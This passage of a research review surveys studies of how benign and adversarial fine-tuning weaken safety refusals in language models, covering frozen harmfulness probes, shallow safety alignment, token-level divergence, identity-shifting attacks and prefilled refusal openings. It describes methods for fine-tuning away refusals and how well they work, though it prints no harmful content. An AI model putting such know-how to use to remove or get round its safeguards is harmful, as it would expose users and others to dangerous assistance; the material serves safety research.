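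Later work on 15 models from four developers supports the contrast between the tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt cannot match both decisions, so if each model's internal score predicts its own decision, the score must also contain information about that decision. Scores from the template token followed each model's own decisions, while scores from the request token were largely independent of them.

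### How a frozen probe works

Cao and colleagues used these two tokens to examine their 138 benign fine-tunes. They collected 720 harmful requests from public test sets and 720 harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. They ran 432 of each kind through the aligned model and recorded the hidden states at one layer and one token. Then they fitted a probe, in this case a logistic regression, which gives each request x the score

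s(x) = w · h(x) + b,

where h(x) is the hidden state after rescaling, and the weights w and offset b make the score high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They fitted a separate probe for every layer at each token. Finally, they froze the weights, the offset and the rescaling, and applied each probe unchanged to the fine-tuned models, using the 288 requests of each kind that they had held back.

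Freezing the probe makes the test stricter, because a frozen probe works only if the fine-tuned model still represents harmfulness in much the same way as the aligned model did. A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model could detect harmfulness even if that representation had changed.

The main measure of separation is d′:

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores,

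where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores, pooled over the two classes. Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the aligned model. A retention of 1 means that the frozen probe separates the classes as well as before, and 0.5 means that half of the separation is left. Cao and colleagues summarized each model by its median retention over the deeper layers, from halfway through the network almost to the end.

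Many other studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it can stay high while a classifier with a fixed threshold fails. Suppose that an aligned model's scores follow a bell curve for each type of request, with an average of 0 for harmless requests, an average of 10 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A classifier that flags anything above 5 makes practically no mistakes. Fine-tuning then lowers the harmful average to 4 and changes nothing else. Retention is now 0.4, but AUROC is still 0.998 because nearly every harmful request still outscores nearly every harmless one. The classifier, however, now misses the 84% of harmful requests that score below 5.

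A threshold can also fail when all the scores shift together, which leaves d′ and AUROC unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the frozen probes to updated versions of public models. In the worst of their 18 main tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

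### After benign fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues found no meaningful loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request token in any of the 138 models. Retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13, and AUROC never fell below 0.9987. Retention was 1.03 even in a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca. In models with weakened refusals, the hidden states typically shifted by about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, but the separation measured by the probe remained intact.

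The result was very different at the template token, where median retention was 0.38 in the 84 fine-tunes that raised harmful compliance by at least ten points and 0.87 in the other 54. With its original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models, compared with at most 3% at the request token. Harmful requests' scores moved toward those of harmless requests, which stayed the same. Few of the scores overlapped, so AUROC remained at 0.981 or higher.

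Models that lost more of the separation at the template token also tended to lose more of their refusals. Across all 138 models, the Spearman rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Among versions of a single model, it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. Retention was related less to the type of training data than to how much the training weakened refusals. GSM8K weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B, where retention fell to between 0.20 and 0.23, the lowest of any LoRA run. However, the same level of retention can correspond to different compliance rates in different models. Some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept less than half of the separation with only a small rise in compliance, while Qwen3-32B kept more than half despite a larger rise.

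Cao and colleagues also scored individual requests on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In aligned Llama-3.1-8B, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at the template token, and the model refused it. After training on Alpaca, the same request scored 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused. The probe at the request token classified the request as harmful throughout.

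Three other harmful requests to the Alpaca-trained model had quite different outcomes. The table gives their scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Request | Request token | Template token | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Lists tools |
| Steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses with a stock sentence |
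| Grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

The score at the template token indicates how likely a model is to refuse, with no sharp cutoff. Among weakened models, the median score was 0.39 for requests that a model answered and 0.62 for requests that it refused. The aligned model's scores for the same requests poorly predicted which ones the weakened models would answer, so fine-tuning did not just affect requests that were already borderline.

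Almost any fine-tuning would change what the model computes at the template token, because the model starts forming its answer there and new training data bring new answers. To estimate this general effect, Cao and colleagues froze another probe that distinguished long requests from short ones. Its median retention at the template token was 0.72 where refusals had held and 0.58 where they had weakened. Retention for harmfulness was higher than for length in the first group (0.87) and lower in the second (0.38), so general disturbance cannot explain the whole result.

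Fitting new probes to the fine-tuned models raised median retention at the template token in the weakened group from 0.38 to 0.67. Some of the information had changed into a form that the frozen probe could not detect, but the new linear probes could not recover the rest.

The researchers took measurements during training in one run per model and dataset. Among the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention at the template token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This order would be expected if the internal change caused the loss of refusals, although both could result from some other change in the network.

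The near-perfect results at the request token are partly due to the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless ones came from different collections, which differ in style as well as content. When Cao and colleagues used new requests from other collections, AUROC at the request token was only 0.83 to 0.96, even in the aligned models. In the fine-tuned models with weakened refusals, median retention on these requests was 0.84 at the request token and 0.46 at the template token. In those whose refusals had held, it was 0.94 and 0.89. On the new requests too, recognition declined less at the request token than at the template token, but benign fine-tuning did not leave it completely intact.

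In a smaller analysis of Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely moved the hidden states of harmful prompts along a harmfulness direction but moved them much further along the compliance direction, which distinguishes compliant answers from refusals.

### After adversarial fine-tuning

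In 2024, Leong and colleagues asked a similar question about deliberate attacks. To compare explicit harmful data with identity-shifting data, they selected versions of the two attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat models that had similar harmfulness scores.

The researchers wrote 110 new harmful requests and combined them with 110 harmless ones from Alpaca. On half of these requests, they calculated the difference between the aligned model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, which gave a direction at each layer. They then tested how well this direction separated the two kinds of request in the other half, both in the aligned model and in the two attacked models. They ran a further test on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and harmless ones from Dolly. They took every hidden state from the last input position, the template token.

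In the aligned model, the probe separated the two kinds of request well from about layer 14 to the last of the 32 layers. After explicit harmful training, it still worked well in the middle layers, but its performance dropped sharply after about layer 19. After identity-shifting training, it performed about as well as in the aligned model at every layer.

Explicit harmful training moved the hidden states of harmful requests much further than those of harmless ones, while identity-shifting training moved both by about the same, smaller distance. Leong and colleagues infer that identity-shifting training moved the states at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Distances alone cannot establish that, but the probe's unchanged performance makes it plausible.

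Leong and colleagues say that fine-tuning on explicit harmful data disrupts the harmfulness signal as it passes through the upper layers, which is a more limited claim than saying it erases the signal. They suggest using probes at layers 14 to 16 to detect harmful requests, because those probes remained accurate after both attacks.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train six aligned models from four families on up to 100 explicitly harmful examples each. After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of AdvBench requests, down from over 90%. The researchers fitted probes to the aligned models at four depths, again at the template token, and applied them unchanged to the attacked models.

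A classifier that looks only at which words a prompt contains can distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe could do well on those prompts by picking up vocabulary. Lee and colleagues therefore made the classification harder by taking both harmful and harmless prompts from a single dataset, on which the word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the frozen probes had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, and they beat the word-based classifier in 67 of 72 tests.

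Their thresholds performed much worse. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.500 (chance) to 0.950, and it was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 tests. The thresholds did worst where fine-tuning had moved the average score furthest. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts often restored part of the accuracy, but less in deeper layers. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy with the new threshold was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 and 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24. Leong and colleagues saw a similar decline toward the deeper layers.

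The AUROC figures are probably somewhat too high, because Lee and colleagues tested the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.824, barely above the word-based classifier's 0.813, to 0.942.

Neither of these studies looked at the request token. Zhao and colleagues did, and they report that training a model to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on its internal belief of harmfulness, which they measure by whether a request's hidden state lies nearer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On their project page, they extend the claim to the model's internal belief about refusal, which is harder to reconcile with the damage that the other two groups measured at the template token. The groups used different measures, and a hidden state can stay nearer to the same cluster even when a probe's score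 for it has changed a lot.

### Fitting the results together

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are arranged by token.

| Training data | Request token | Template token |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Separation intact, or slightly reduced on unfamiliar requests (Cao and colleagues) | Separation shrinks as refusals weaken, but the ranking survives (Cao and colleagues) |
| Explicit harmful | Little change (Zhao and colleagues) | Ranking largely survives, but thresholds often fail (Lee and colleagues); probe performance drops in the upper layers (Leong and colleagues) |
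| Identity-shifting | Not tested in these studies | Close to the aligned model (Leong and colleagues) |

The drop that Leong and colleagues found after explicit harmful training does not establish that harmful data erase recognition, because they read only the template token, where benign data also weaken the signal. The depths are similar too. Layer 19 of 32 is about 60% of the way through the network. In the models that Cao and colleagues studied, the fine-tunes with weakened refusals began to diverge from the others at between 30% and 69% of the depth and had their lowest retention in the last third of the layers. Someone who read only the template token after benign fine-tuning could easily have concluded that benign data erase recognition as well.

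Explicitly harmful data may do more damage of the same kind, but the published figures are not enough to tell. Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.750 after harmful training, compared with a minimum of 0.981 after benign training, but they used harder prompts. On those prompts, new probes fitted to three of the aligned models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B) reached only 0.946 to 0.976 before any attack.

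The attacked models had also almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests, while most of the benign fine-tunes still answered fewer than half of them. None of these studies applied the same probe and prompts to benign and harmful fine-tunes that comply equally often, which a fair comparison would require. The results at both tokens are so far compatible with a single kind of change that grows as models refuse less.

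Identity-shifting data may be the exception. Training on them barely changed the signal at the template token, although the model became about as harmful as it did after explicit harmful training. On this measure, benign data are closer to explicit harmful data than to identity-shifting data. This may be because many identity-shifting answers start with the same self-introduction whatever the request. A model can learn that opening by moving its states for all requests in the same way, without bringing those for harmful and harmless requests closer together.

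That explanation is untested, and the finding comes from ten training examples and one model from 2023. The result may also be hard to replicate on newer models, since Wang and colleagues found that identity-shifting data had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Does surviving recognition mean that safety training survived?

At the request tokens, the fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests, even though it fails to refuse them. This supports suppression only if the distinction came from safety training. Lee and colleagues checked this with three base models, the pretrained versions of some of the aligned models. They gave the base and aligned versions identical input, including the chat template, and fitted a new probe to each. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned ones. At matching depths, safety training and the rest of the chat training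 had added only 0.026 to 0.043. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation that survives their attack comes from pretraining.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted harmfulness probes to base models from four families and applied them to later versions, one trained for chat and one for reasoning. The probes kept a similar AUROC, even though the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, steering the finished chat model with directions from late stages of pretraining had a modest effect, while directions from any stage after pretraining had a much stronger one. Chat training therefore seems to build on an existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and to give it more influence over the model's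 behavior.

A model that had never had safety training could pass a test of whether it recognizes harmful requests and still answer all of them. The signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests survives fine-tuning, so the model has not lost the ability to tell them apart. This does not show whether fine-tuning only weakened the link from recognition to refusal or removed it, so that the model would have to learn it again.

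Measurements at the template token might reveal more about that link, but here too Cao and colleagues did not measure d′ in base models. If a base model's separation at that token were about 0.4 of the aligned model's, a benign fine-tune with a retention of 0.38 would have lost roughly all the separation that chat training had added there. If the base model's separation were far lower, much of what chat training added would have survived.

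It is also unclear how much the probes detect beyond the wording of a request. A model that explains how to rob a bank must still represent that the request is about robbery, so a probe that detects alarming topics should almost necessarily still work after fine-tuning. Mishra and colleagues tested probes on harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded or framed persuasively. At the request token, their best probes did about as well as text-only classifiers trained on the same examples. Tsatsos found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

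Cao and colleagues partly answer this concern with XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs dangerous requests with similarly worded safe ones. Median retention at the request token on these pairs was 0.96 in models with weakened refusals. Benign fine-tuning preserved most of what the aligned model's probe could detect beyond obvious vocabulary.

Even a probe that detected harmfulness perfectly would show only that the information is available, and the rest of the network might not use it. The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that aligned models can act on the harmfulness direction. Cao and colleagues make no such causal claim about their fine-tuned models and leave open whether the signal that survives at the request token could be used to restore refusals.

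## How far into the answer does the damage reach?

Fine-tuning weakened the signal for harmful requests at the template token, where the network predicts only the first token of its answer. A refusal can run to several hundred tokens, each predicted separately. If fine-tuning changes only the opening, a model that happens to begin with "I'm sorry" should still go on to refuse, but if it changes later predictions too, the model may apologize and then help. If adversarial data remove more of the safety behavior, as hypothesized, their effects should reach further into the answer than those of benign data.

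### Why refusals depend on their first few words

Aligned models almost always begin their refusals with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues followed up the 2023 experiments in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) by giving two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

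Such openings have a strong effect even on models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than the first few tokens of its answers. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

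To find out how deep the change went, they compared the predictions of aligned and base models one token at a time. At each position, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. For position k in an answer y to a request x, it is

D_k = Σ_v p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ],

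where v runs over the vocabulary and y_<k stands for the tokens before position k. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose that only two openings are possible, a refusing one and a complying one. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is about 2.0.

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence at each token of harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the 330 requests. The value at the twentieth token therefore reflects what the aligned model would predict after nineteen tokens of a harmful answer. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence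 fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

An aligned model that is already partway into a harmful answer thus behaves much like its base model. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of the completed answers were harmful, and with forty tokens, 57.0% were. But the divergence reflects every difference between a chat model and its base, not just safety training. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model still favored more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

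Qi and colleagues suggest one reason that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer, which is that the training examples rarely show a recovery from a harmful opening. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning have no natural reason to write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

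Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to training. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training loss for that token is −log p, and the gradient with respect to the token's score is −(1 − p). The size of this gradient is 0.95 for a surprising token with p = 0.05, but only 0.01 for a predictable one with p = 0.99. Since a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, most of the gradient comes from the opening tokens.

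Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this result for the ideal case in which the later tokens are almost certain. Real text is less predictable. In base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, so later tokens should still contribute to training, though less than the first ones. Bach and colleagues give another reason for this difference. Early positions influence all the predictions that follow, so they receive training signals from many tokens at once.

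Safety training can avoid this pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training that draws on a model's own reasoning. With this training, divergence from the base model stayed high over later tokens on safety prompts but low on general prompts. However, most models in the fine-tuning studies had conventional safety training.

### What fine-tuning changes, token by token

If refusals depend on a few tokens, a few updates might undo them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 explicitly harmful examples. The harmful compliance rate was 1.5% before training, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

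Both the training loss and the gradients were largest for the first few tokens of the harmful answers, because the aligned model assigned a very low probability to a compliant opening. The researchers then generated answers to the test requests with the partly trained models and measured the KL divergence from the original aligned model at each token. As training progressed, the divergence grew much faster at the start of the answer than further on. Safety training shows the same imbalance, which Lyu and colleagues' reasoning helps to explain. They found that, after the first few tokens, base models continued harmful answers about as confidently as refusals.

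Qi and colleagues report the gradient at each token when fine-tuning on two benign datasets, Samsum (summaries of chat conversations) and SQL Create Context (questions to be turned into database queries). As with harmful data, the gradients were much larger for the first few tokens. However, the paper reports no corresponding KL divergence for benign fine-tuning, and a large gradient at a training token does not show how much the model's answers to harmful requests change at that position.

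The likely reason is different, though. Chat training makes a model assign very high probability to friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. Fine-tuning therefore makes large corrections to the model's openings. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that these corrections also affect the openings of refusals.

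The timing fits their suggestion. Harmful compliance reached 22.1% after ten updates on Samsum and 13.6% after ten on SQL Create Context. More than 600 updates raised it only slightly further, to 25.5% and 14.9%.

In the same paper, the researchers repeated the training with a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first ten updates. The warm-up reduced harmful compliance from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on Samsum, from 15.4% to 3.3% after SQL Create Context, and from 79.5% to 44.8% after identity-shifting data. It made almost no difference after explicitly harmful training (89.4% with the warm-up and 88.9% without it).

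Benign data of this kind seem to damage safety mostly through a few oversized early training steps, which a gentler start avoids. Harmful examples push the model toward compliance throughout training, so a gentler start only delays the damage. But these results come from one model and two narrow tasks with unusually abrupt answers, and they may not apply to general instruction datasets such as Alpaca.

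Fine-tuning affects more than the opening of an answer. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a customized model's predictions with those of the original aligned model and of a model trained on harmful data. The customized model's predictions moved furthest toward the harmful model's in the first few tokens, but they also shifted clearly at later positions. Excluding the first five tokens of every answer from training improved safety only slightly, and the model learned its new task less well. Some of the datasets mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the later shift benign data alone would cause.

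### The first token after two kinds of attack

Leong and colleagues collected the most common first tokens of answers to harmful requests and measured how each of their two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat changed those tokens' logits. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. Lowering one token's logit by 1 divides its odds relative to an unchanged token by about 2.7.

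| Change in first-token logits | Explicit harmful | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Average for suppressed tokens, mostly refusal openings | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Average for boosted tokens, mostly compliant openings | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Largest gain | "1" (+12.9) | "Ful" (+9.1) |

Both attacks made compliant openings more likely by about the same amount, but explicit harmful training suppressed refusals much more. Its average drop of 7.0 divides a token's odds by about 1,100, while the other attack's drop of 3.9 divides them by about 50. The two averages cover slightly different tokens, but the gap is wider for the eight suppressed tokens that appear in both lists, where the average drops were 8.0 and 3.9. The boosted tokens probably reflect the form of the training answers as well as a willingness to help, since "1" is the natural start of a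 numbered list.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, Leong and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the output of a module partway through the network directly into token scores, as if it were the final output. Each layer has two main modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the state at each token separately.

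The MLP in the last of the 32 layers contributed most to the shift in both attacked models. It strongly promoted compliant openings and had comparatively little effect on refusing ones. Attention modules after about layer 23 also promoted compliant openings in both models. The attacks differed in their effect on the MLPs at around layers 18 to 23. Explicit harmful training made these MLPs contribute less to refusing tokens, whereas identity-shifting training barely changed their contribution. After explicit harmful training, the harmfulness signal at the template token also begins to fail in this part of the network, and Leong and colleagues infer that the weakened MLPs are the cause.

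Both attacks add a late push toward compliance, and explicit harmful training also weakens the push toward refusal that comes before it. Guo and colleagues examined a benign case by applying the logit lens to the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they subtracted the highest logit among selected complying tokens from the highest among selected refusing tokens. Before fine-tuning, this margin became positive near the output, so the model favored refusal. Afterward, the refusing tokens' logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the complying tokens' logits rose earlier and further, and the margin never became positive.

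That looks more like the identity-shifting result than the explicit harmful one, because a refusal signal still builds up and a stronger compliance signal overrides it. The comparison is loose, since the models and word lists differ. The surviving refusal signal may also be damaged. Cao and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning moves the internal states of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones at this same token. The logit lens also shows only what intermediate states would predict, not whether they cause the answer.

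### Starting the refusal for the model

If a fine-tuned model has only lost the ability to start a refusal, it should complete one when given the opening words. Guo and colleagues tested this after benign fine-tuning, and Leong and colleagues tested it after both kinds of attack.

Guo and colleagues made two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training, then fine-tuned each on 100 Alpaca examples. When they made every answer begin with "I'm sorry", harmful compliance fell from 85.70% to 34.85% in the version trained on 256 extra safety examples and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the version trained on about 10,000.

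Leong and colleagues used longer openings. For each harmful request, they sampled five refusals from the original aligned model, cut them off at various lengths and had the attacked models continue them. They then divided the number of unsafe answers with the supplied opening by the number without it. This ratio stayed at around one half even with openings of up to 50 tokens. The identity-shifted model did worse than the one trained on explicit harmful data, producing unsafe content after almost any refusal opening.

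The same scale can be used for Guo and colleagues' figures and for the earlier results for a base model that never had safety training.

| Model | Supplied opening | Share of harmful answers that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with 256 safety examples, after benign training | "I'm sorry" | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with about 10,000 safety examples, after benign training | "I'm sorry" | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, after explicit harmful training | Up to 50 tokens of a refusal | About half |
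| Llama-2-7B-Chat, after identity-shifting training | Up to 50 tokens of a refusal | Generally more than after explicit harmful training |
| Llama-2-7B base model | "I apologize" | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B base model | "I apologize, but I cannot" | 3% |

These results support the idea that adversarial data do deeper damage. The attacked models received much longer openings, taken from real refusals of the same requests, and still returned to harmful content more often than the benignly fine-tuned models did after two-word openings. They also did worse than a base model, which has had no safety training. If the attacks had only removed safety training, the attacked models should have completed refusals about as reliably as the base model. The attacks seem to have added a new behavior, continuing to a compliant answer whatever the opening, rather than suppressing or removing the original safety behavior.

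Identity-shifting data may teach this especially well, because they train the model to introduce itself at some length before doing what the user asked. A model that has learned to treat its opening as a preamble to the real answer could treat an apology the same way. No one has tested this, but it would explain how the identity-shifted model could keep more of its refusal signal at the first token and still be worse at completing a refusal.

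The comparison is inconclusive, mainly because earlier safety training has such a large effect. Guo and colleagues' two models started from the same chat model and had the same benign fine-tuning and the same test, yet 41% of the harmful answers remained in one and 4% in the other. The 41% figure is not far from the result after explicit harmful training. Llama-2-7B-Chat had different safety training from both, and benign fine-tuning might have left it just as unable to complete a refusal.

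The measurements also differ. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge answers to one set of requests, while Leong and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard on another set. The fine-tuning runs had the same learning rate, but the benign ones lasted about 25 updates and the attacks only five. If anything, the shorter attacks make the depth of the adversarial damage more striking. A fair test would compare benign, explicit harmful and identity-shifted versions of one model that answer equally many harmful requests without help, and would give each version the same openings.

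Guo and colleagues argue that because a fixed opening adds no knowledge of safety, its success suggests that the model's internal representations of safety are intact. The base-model results weaken this argument, because an apology also prevents most harmful answers in a model with no safety training to preserve. The 4% figure is well below the 21% that a similarly short apology left in the Llama-2 base model, so some of the larger amount of safety training may have survived. But GPT-4o wrote the refusals in that training data, and if many of them began with "I'm sorry", the model could simply have learned a strong link between those words and a refusal.

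Leong and colleagues also tried adding Llama 2's standard safety system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. It helped both attacked models complete their refusals, but only slightly. Guo and colleagues did not run this test on their benign models. A safety prompt worked much better on the reasoning model that Li, Si and colleagues studied, but they used a different prompt and did not supply a refusal.

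Reasoning models also respond strongly to a short opening. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, made two of them begin their reasoning with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety". Harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the other, and eight-token openings worked no better. An internal refusal signal was partly intact while the models read the request, but it dropped sharply at the first token they generated. This pattern resembles shallow damage from harmless training, but the study compared the reasoning models with related chat models and not with their own earlier versions, so it does not show that reasoning training caused the drop.

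### When a refusal turns into help

A model can begin a refusal and then abandon it even without a forced opening. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 300 harmful computer-security examples. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by the probability the model assigned to opening with a refusal.

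| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began with a refusal, then became harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 answers, 83 started as refusals and turned harmful. Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, more than two thirds of its answers still included harmful content. This result agrees with Leong and colleagues' finding about explicit harmful data and extends it to a newer model and to openings the model generated itself.

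It also shows that harmful training can leave the opening of a refusal largely in place while breaking the rest. The step-by-step results for Llama-2 suggest almost the opposite. The difference may come from the training data, the model or the way each group scored openings. Tian and colleagues did not test benign fine-tuning in this experiment, so it is unclear whether ordinary programming data would have a similar effect.

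The evidence on identity-shifting data conflicts. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that methods that enforce a refusal in the first few tokens easily stopped an identity-shifting attack but did very little against explicit harmful data. This suggests that identity-shifting data does the shallower damage, but Leong and colleagues found that the identity-shifted model was worse at completing refusals. Differences in the models or in how refusals were enforced may explain the conflict. *No, of Course I Can!* shows that harmless-looking data can also change a model's behavior after the opening, so the depth of damage does not depend simply on whether the training text is harmful.

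### Safety training beyond the opening

The first few tokens are not the only ones that matter in a refusal. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for important tokens at every position. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, and at each point in its answers they compared the probabilities it gave to every token with those from the base model. For each token v, they calculated

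d(v) = average over requests and positions of [ p_aligned(v) − p_base(v) ],

and called the 50 tokens with the highest values safety tokens. The top ten include "I" and "cannot", which often open a refusal, but also "or", "but", "provide" and "assistant", which tend to come later.

The researchers then changed the logits of these safety tokens throughout the answer in Qwen2.5-7B. Without any change, the model gave harmful answers to 33.5% of the test requests. Adding 5 to the safety tokens' logits reduced this to 0.5%, while the rate was 35.0% when they added 5 to the logits of random tokens instead. Blocking the safety tokens raised the rate to 41.5%, compared with 34.0% for blocking random tokens.

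Boosting these tokens clearly makes refusals more likely, but blocking them added only eight points, so the model must have had other ways to avoid harmful answers. The experiment also cannot show how much of the effect came from the opening, because it applied the change at every position.

When the model was fine-tuned on math problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in its safety tokens fell along with its safety score. Wang and colleagues use this result to motivate a defense that protects those tokens during training. However, the two declines could have a common cause. And because the dataset combined harmful and benign examples, the result cannot show whether the two kinds affect different tokens.

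Qi and colleagues studied depth more directly by changing it. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training in which some answers began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then switched to a refusal. To preserve the model's usual behavior, they added ordinary Alpaca requests with the model's own answers. After this training, the KL divergence from the base model stayed much higher over the later tokens of harmful answers. When they started the retrained model's answers with 40 tokens of harmful content, 4.5% of the completed answers were harmful, compared with 57.0% for the original model. They then fine-tuned both models on the same data.

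| Fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, original model | Harmful compliance, deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Identity-shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Deeper safety training prevented most of the damage from Samsum and SQL Create Context, but more than half of the answers were still harmful after either adversarial attack. These results would be expected if benign fine-tuning mainly disrupted the opening of an answer and left the model able to return to a refusal later, while adversarial fine-tuning damaged that ability too.

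The attacks did far more damage to the original model than benign fine-tuning did, which weakens this comparison and much of the other evidence on depth. Deepening the alignment cut the rate of harmful answers by 91% after fine-tuning on Samsum and by 38% after explicit harmful training. In percentage points, though, the cut was larger for the harmful data (34 points) than for Samsum (21 points). The attacks also repeated 100 examples for 25 epochs, while the benign runs lasted three. A weaker attack that raised the original model's harmful compliance to only 23%, as Samsum did, might also have failed against the deepened model.

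## Do the two kinds of fine-tuning change the same parts of the network?

Benign and adversarial fine-tuning can both make a model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, but they can do so through different layers. Observing the model's internal states is not enough to identify the layers responsible, because a state can change without affecting the answer. Several research groups have therefore intervened in the network directly or measured which weights its refusals depend on.

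### Moving states from one model to another

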